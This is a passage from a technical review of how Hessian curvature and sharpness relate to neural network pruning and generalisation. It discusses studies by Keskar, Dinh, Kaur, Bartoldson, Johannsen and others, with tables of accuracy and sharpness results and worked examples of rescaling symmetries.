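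The method was more accurate than the other pruning methods tested at 80% and 90% sparsity on deliberately corrupted images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and it preserved accuracy on clean images. These results reflect both the larger radius and a new importance score, the absolute value of the weight multiplied by an estimate of the curvature along it. Ueno and colleagues derive the score by dividing the second-order estimate of damage by the size of the weight. The score protects small weights in high-curvature directions more than Optimal Brain Damage does, so it could improve pruning without making the network flatter.

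### Lower curvature or smaller steps

Methods that only reshape the weights can do as well as methods that seek flatness. SFW, one of the methods Yun and colleagues compared, constrains the weights towards sparse vectors during training and has no sharpness term. A ResNet-18 trained with SFW kept 92.5% accuracy at 92% sparsity, 92.2% at 94% and 84.2% at 96%, well above SAM at each level. At 96% sparsity, adding an ordinary ℓ1 penalty to SAM raised accuracy from 48.4% to 82.8%, and adding DeepHoyer, another sparsity penalty, raised it to 90.1%. WCR's 92.1% was the highest, but any penalty that pushed small weights towards zero produced most of the gain.

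Such penalties are so effective because they shrink the pruning step. If weights follow a normal distribution, the smallest 92% of them hold about 62% of the sum of squares. If training reduces that share to 1% without changing the total, the squared size of the step, R², falls about 62-fold. At the same curvature, the estimated damage falls by the same factor, and few methods could lower curvature by that much.

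Flatness itself can still help, since Paul and colleagues' results with random pruning depend on the spectrum as well as on distance. But a training change that helps at one sparsity may not help at another. In 2023, Zhou, Yang and colleagues proposed a three-regime model of pruning that treats training settings, such as the number of epochs, as a temperature and the amount of network left after pruning as a load. Raising the temperature before pruning helped at some loads and hurt at others.

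For the vision transformer that Yun and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, the better optimizer depended on sparsity. At 60% sparsity, SGD gave 86.3% accuracy and SAM 84.8%. At 80%, SGD gave 51.1% and SAM 64.1%. Part of the reason is that the SAM network was 2.5 percentage points less accurate before pruning but lost less accuracy when pruned.

Measuring two quantities for the same cut would help separate the explanations. The estimated damage is

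½ × R² × (δᵀHδ/R²),

where the last factor is the curvature along the pruning step. It takes one Hessian-vector product to compute. If a training method lowers R² but not this curvature, it works by shrinking the weights that pruning removes. If it lowers the curvature but not R², flatness is the better explanation. In normalised networks, each layer has to be rescaled to a standard size first, since otherwise a change in weight scale could look like either effect.

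## What curvature can and cannot show about generalisation

Generalisation is how well a network performs on new data, which can be poor even when the network fits its training examples almost perfectly. Researchers usually measure it as test accuracy, or as the gap between training and test accuracy. Flatter networks often generalise better, but researchers have also run experiments that lowered λmax without improving test accuracy, or changed test accuracy without much effect on λmax.

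### The flat-minimum hypothesis

In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed that networks generalise better at flat minima, which they described as large regions of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. One argument for this is that the weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely. If the loss may rise by at most ε, the weights must stay within √(2ε/λ) of the minimum along a direction with curvature λ. Cutting the curvature a hundredfold makes this range ten times as wide, which saves about 3.3 bits per direction. Models with shorter descriptions can memorise fewer quirks of the training data, so they should do better on new data.

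Another argument assumes that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If the minimum shifts by 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100, the loss at the trained weights rises by 0.5, compared with only 0.005 for the same shift along a direction with curvature 1.

The argument that flatter minima generalise better assumes that the minimum shifts equally far in steep and flat directions, which the running example contradicts. If we add random noise of variance σ² to each target, the average squared shift along an eigenvector is σ²/λ, so the minimum moves further in flat directions. A shift of a given size raises the loss less in those directions, and the two effects cancel. The expected rise in loss along each eigenvector is ½λ × σ²/λ = ½σ², whatever the curvature.

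The best-known early evidence comes from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set. Computing Hessian eigenvalues would have taken too long, so they searched for the largest rise in loss within a small box around the trained weights. The sharpness values below are that rise as a percentage of one plus the loss.

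| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
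| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 13 | 422 |

Large batches gave sharper and less accurate networks in all six cases, but the increase in sharpness was a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. Sharpness rose about 170-fold in the digit classifier, which lost 0.2 points of accuracy, and only ninefold in the shallow CIFAR-100 network, which lost 3.1 points. Batch size could also affect sharpness and accuracy separately. Keskar and colleagues found that data augmentation and adversarial training narrowed the accuracy gap for large batches but still led to relatively sharp minima.

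### The same function with different curvature

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that curvature can change when the network's predictions do not. Consider a network with two weights in sequence and the loss

L = ½(ab − 1)².

Any weights with ab = 1 fit perfectly, and there the Hessian is

[[b², 1], [1, a²]],

with eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so they do equally well on any new data. But λmax is 2 for the first and 100.01 for the second. The trace changes by the same amount, because the other eigenvalue is zero.

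Rescaling can change the pseudo-condition number too. If we add a second pair of weights with the same kind of loss, ½(cd − 1)², and start all four weights at 1, both non-zero eigenvalues are 2, so their ratio is 1. Rescaling only the first pair to (10, 0.1) raises the ratio to about 50.

The ReLU rescaling described earlier has the same effect. Multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by α and dividing the weights out of it by α divides the curvature along each incoming weight by α², so a small enough α makes λmax as large as we like. Dinh and colleagues prove that in deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. They also show that changing the variables used to describe a network can change whether a minimum is sharp or flat.

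Rescaling a pruned network leaves its zero weights at zero. If a sparse network has a lower λmax than a dense one, we could therefore rescale the sparse network to give it the higher λmax, without changing its mask or its predictions.

The objection applies to generalisation but not to training stability. At η = 0.1, λmax correctly predicts that gradient descent is stable near (1, 1), where λmax is below the limit of 20, and unstable near (10, 0.1), where λmax is far above it.

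### Whether training reaches such points

A common reply is that ordinary training would never arrive at weights like (10, 0.1). This is plausible in the two-weight example because gradient descent with very small steps changes a² and b² at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. This difference is 0 at (1, 1) and 99.99 at (10, 0.1), so training that starts with weights of similar size will not reach (10, 0.1).

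The reply is weaker for pruned networks. In a ReLU network without normalisation or weight decay, the corresponding constant for each hidden neuron is the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Pruning can reduce one sum much more than the other. If both sums start at 2 and pruning reduces them to 1.9 and 0.5, the difference rises from 0 to 1.4, and retraining with very small steps preserves it. Pruning can therefore create some of the imbalance that ordinary training avoids, although probably nothing as extreme as (10, 0.1).

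### Correcting for scale and symmetry

Another reply is to use scale-adjusted sharpness, which moves each weight in proportion to its size. The resulting matrix has entries wᵢHᵢⱼwⱼ, the same as the score Hessian in S2AP. In the two-weight example, this matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 1]] at both points, so the adjusted λmax is 2 at both. Omae and colleagues mention ASAM, a version of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) that uses this kind of adjustment.

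Adjusting each weight separately doesn't account for every symmetry. If a network's output is the dot product of two weight vectors, a and b, and the target is 1, the adjusted λmax is 2 when both vectors are (1, 0). Rotating both by 45 degrees leaves the output unchanged but lowers the adjusted λmax to 1. The ordinary λmax is 2 in both positions, so here the adjustment has introduced a dependence on rotation.

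A transformer's attention mechanism compares pieces of text or images using dot products, and many different weight settings give the same dot products. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) argues that existing sharpness measures correlate weakly with generalisation in transformers because they ignore the rich symmetries this creates. It proposes treating all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point and measuring sharpness in the resulting quotient space.

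*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to networks with one hidden layer, where reordering or rescaling the neurons leaves the output unchanged. Some of the flatness around such a network therefore comes from its parameterisation, whatever function it has learned.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves that if a simplified version of SGD is stable around a solution, the corrected Hessian trace has an upper limit. A low corrected trace limits how sharply the outputs respond to changes in the inputs, which leads to a bound on generalisation. This links training stability to test performance more directly than raw λmax does. But the theorem concerns solutions that fit every training example, and many heavily pruned networks do not fit them all.

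Removing symmetries also leaves open how to measure distance. In the two-weight example, the curvature at the minimum is 1 if we describe the network by its product p = ab, but 9 if we use q, where p = q³. Some researchers use the Fisher matrix to measure distance by how much the network's predictions change. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reviews measures of this kind. But where the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian, the curvature relative to it is 1 in every direction that isn't flat, so we can't use it to distinguish one minimum from another.

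*Monge SAM* (Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, 2025) makes sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) independent of the choice of variables by using a distance derived from the loss surface. *Rényi Sharpness* uses only the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, but it is protected against rescaling only when it is applied to each layer separately.

A third approach combines sharpness with the size of the weights. Its basis is a family of results called PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the test error of a network whose weights have random noise added. For n training examples and noise of variance σ², the test error is at most the training error plus roughly

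√(K/2n), where K = ‖w‖²/2σ².

A flatter network tolerates larger noise, which lowers K. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that rescaling often moves sharpness and weight norm in opposite directions, so a measure that combines them is more robust than sharpness alone. The two changes cancel exactly in a batch-normalised layer, where doubling the weights also doubles the noise they tolerate. In the two-weight network, however, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the squared norm 50-fold and also makes the loss 50 times as sensitive to noise, so the changes do not cancel.

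There is still no standard measure of sharpness. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) includes five in its benchmark, one of which accounts for how far the weights moved during training.

### Five ways to separate λmax from test accuracy

In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023) changed common training settings and compared the networks that SGD reached, without artificial rescaling. In most experiments, they trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation and stopped at 99% training accuracy.

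| Change | λmax | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, large batches | Falls | Levels off |
| Larger batches with a proportionally higher learning rate | Falls | About the same |
| Stronger SAM, large batches | Falls | The same or slightly lower |
| Very high dropout | Falls | Falls |
| Adding batch normalisation | Similar in most cases | Lower at low learning rates, higher at high ones |

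With batches of 100, raising the learning rate η lowered λmax and improved test accuracy, as the flat-minimum hypothesis predicts. With batches of 5,000, λmax also fell, staying close to 2/η, but accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain learning rate. This fits the edge of stability, where λmax mostly reflects the learning rate. Some small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks with similar λmax. The benefit of a higher learning rate faded gradually as batch size increased, so this pattern didn't depend on choosing two extreme batch sizes.

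When batches are small, test accuracy depends mainly on the ratio of batch size to learning rate. Kaur and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.025 and the batch size from 100 to 500, keeping the ratio at 20,000. λmax fell while accuracy hardly changed. They found the same pattern in a 32-layer ResNet without batch normalisation.

With small batches, a larger radius ρ in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowered λmax and raised accuracy. With large batches, it still lowered λmax, but accuracy stayed level or dropped slightly. The result depends on the architecture. SAM improved accuracy at both batch sizes when VGG-11 had batch normalisation, though that test used only one random seed.

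Dropout switches off random neurons during training. In a network with two hidden layers trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, switching off up to 20% of the neurons slightly improved accuracy. Higher rates kept lowering the top Hessian eigenvalue, λmax, but eventually reduced accuracy. For example, with batches of 100 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, a dropout rate of 70% gave both a lower λmax and lower test accuracy than a rate of 10%.

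Adding batch normalisation to VGG-11 reduced accuracy at low learning rates and improved it at high ones. At most learning rates, λmax was about the same with and without it. In the small-batch runs at low learning rates, the normalised networks were slightly flatter but less accurate.

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that lowering λmax is neither sufficient nor necessary for better generalisation. λmax and accuracy improved together in some small-batch runs, so λmax and generalisation may still be related. Kaur and colleagues note that their results may not hold for other measures, such as the trace. All the networks were fairly small, and none was pruned.

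Wang and Roberts found that the top eigenvectors of the Hessian rotate when training becomes unstable, and that in some cases the amount of rotation predicted generalisation better than sharpness did. Starting with a high learning rate also had benefits that lasted after the rate was reduced. λmax can rise again after such a reduction, so its value at the end of training may not reflect what helped.

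### Less stable pruning, flatter networks

The most direct evidence on pruned networks comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who found that less stable pruning (a larger immediate drop in accuracy) tended to go with higher final accuracy. The differences were small in their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The stability values are averages over pruning steps.

| Filters removed | Total weights removed | Stability | Final test accuracy |
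|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, many small cuts | 46% | 99.96% | 87.65% |
| Smallest, fewer large cuts | 46% | 99.47% | 87.72% |
| Largest, fewer large cuts | 46% | 98.90% | 88.03% |
| Smallest, many small cuts | 59% | 99.94% | 87.52% |
| Smallest, fewer large cuts | 59% | 98.91% | 87.95% |
| Largest, fewer large cuts | 59% | 98.14% | 87.48% |

The two best results both came at about 98.9% stability, and less stable pruning did worse. The whole range is only about half a percentage point.

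The benefit of pruning did not depend on having fewer weights. In VGG11, setting the chosen filters to zero for 50 batches and then letting them train again led to about the same final accuracy as removing them permanently. Adding random noise to the filters for long enough also helped. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore suggest that pruning acts like noise during training and pushes the network towards flatter regions.

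To test this, they estimated the 100 largest Hessian eigenvalues of the VGG11 networks near the end of training and used their sum as an approximate trace. Less stable pruning led to a lower sum, and networks with a lower sum were more accurate. Their weights could also move further along the top eigenvectors before the loss rose by 0.1. An advantage of this comparison is that the pruned networks all had the same number of weights.

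The study's main weakness is that it computed the Hessian on 512 test images. A network that is more accurate on test images will often be more confident about them, and cross-entropy loss has lower curvature when a network is confident and correct. Some of the link between flatness and test accuracy may therefore be an artefact of measuring curvature on test images. Computing the Hessian on training images instead would remove this problem.

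Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a measure that combines the Hessian, H, with C, a matrix describing how much the gradient varies from example to example. The measure is based on the Takeuchi information criterion, which estimates the gap between test and training loss as the trace of H⁻¹C divided by the number of examples. They used a simpler ratio, the trace of C divided by the trace of H. Earlier work they cite found the combination especially predictive, and the ratio tracked accuracy well in their own networks, but they don't claim that it did better than the Hessian eigenvalues.

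Because the trace of H is in the denominator of the ratio, a flatter network has a larger predicted gap if C stays the same, contrary to what the flat-minimum hypothesis suggests. In these experiments, less stable pruning lowered both traces and their ratio, so the trace of C must have fallen proportionally more. By this measure, the better networks benefited from more consistent gradients, despite their lower curvature.

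### Comparing networks at different sparsities

Comparing the curvature of a dense network with that of a sparse one is harder than comparing networks of the same size. Saleem and colleagues found that the best solution for a sparse network can look sharp in the space of all the weights, so the Hessian has to be masked to exclude the pruned weights. Even then, at least three other differences between the networks can make the comparison misleading.

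The number of weights can affect comparisons of curvature. Using total trace instead of trace per kept weight can reverse a result, and other measures have similar problems. Keskar and colleagues measure sharpness by the largest rise in loss within a box around the solution. They designed the box to make sharpness independent of a network's size and sparsity, but its corners are further from the centre when there are more weights. If the curvature is the same along every weight, the largest rise in loss is proportional to the number of weights. The box also lets weights at zero move, so it would include the removed weights unless a mask held them at zero.

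PAC-Bayes bounds must also account for the choice of mask. If we treat every mask of ResNet-20 at 90% sparsity as equally likely beforehand, choosing one after seeing the data adds about 88,000 to the complexity term K. With 50,000 training examples, this alone adds about 0.94 to the bound on the error rate, and an error rate can't exceed 1. A mask chosen without looking at the data avoids this penalty.

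Pruning also changes the size of the weights. If weights follow a normal distribution, the largest 10% account for about 44% of the sum of squares. Removing the rest cuts the squared norm by more than half, while the typical kept weight is about twice as large as the typical weight before pruning. In a batch-normalised layer, the smaller norm alone would multiply the curvature by about 2.3 without changing what the layer computes. The upper limit on λmax that Omae and colleagues derived for a small classifier depends on both the size of the weights and the number of hidden units, and pruning can change both. Scale-adjusted sharpness corrects for much of the effect of weight size, but not for the number of hidden units.

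Finally, the networks may have different training losses. Undertraining can make a sparse network look flat, and equal training accuracy does not guarantee equal loss. Suppose two networks classify every training example correctly, but one gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.999. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is about ten times as high in the first, so λmax may be much higher too.

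A study also has to state whether it predicts test accuracy or the gap between training and test accuracy. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) gives an extreme example of how the two can differ. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 images had a gap of only 4 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for SGD with batches of 32. But its test accuracy was 32.7%, compared with 85.5% for SGD, because it had barely learned the training data. A badly undertrained sparse network could also have a small gap despite poor test accuracy.

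### Curvature and sparse subnetworks in one study

Johannsen also measured λmax and trained sparse subnetworks, but did not combine the two. The curvature measurements cover just two dense networks.

| Batch size | Learning rate listed for this batch size | λmax | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.005 | 0.19 | 85.78% |
| 1,024 | 0.08 | 2.24 | 84.17% |

The flatter network was more accurate, as Keskar and colleagues also found, but the design can't show that flatness was the reason. The small-batch network took 32 times as many steps over the same number of epochs, which may have made its predictions more confident and so lowered its curvature. Its ratio of learning rate to batch size was also twice as high, and Kaur and colleagues found that this ratio largely determines test accuracy when batches are small. We also can't tell how much λmax varies between runs, because there is only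 one value per batch size and no error bars.

Batch normalisation probably makes the rescaling problem worse, because it lets the weights in a layer grow or shrink freely without changing the output. Johannsen suggests instead that it partly protects these measurements from the rescaling objection. Dinh and colleagues reached their strongest conclusions for weight normalisation, a related method, and expected batch normalisation to behave similarly. The two networks could have different λmax partly because their weights grew by different amounts. The results are also inconsistent, as a network of the same size scored 65.8% in another experiment on CIFAR-10, about 19 points lower, with no explanation.

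The pruning experiments are better controlled, with five random seeds each. The networks kept most of their accuracy after iterative magnitude pruning and rewinding to the initial weights.

| Weights kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 84.87% |
| 70% | 85.27% |
| 30% | 84.74% |
| 10% | 83.72% |
| 10%, new random weights | 80.92% |
| 5% | 81.48% |

The two groups that kept 10% of their weights would be ideal for testing the flat-minimum hypothesis, since they have the same sparsity but differ by 2.8 percentage points in accuracy. However, Johannsen did not measure λmax in either. Saleem and colleagues made a similar comparison and found larger top eigenvalues after a random restart than after rewinding. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but the results come from different networks and training recipes, so they can't show whether the sharper networks were less accurate because of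 their curvature.
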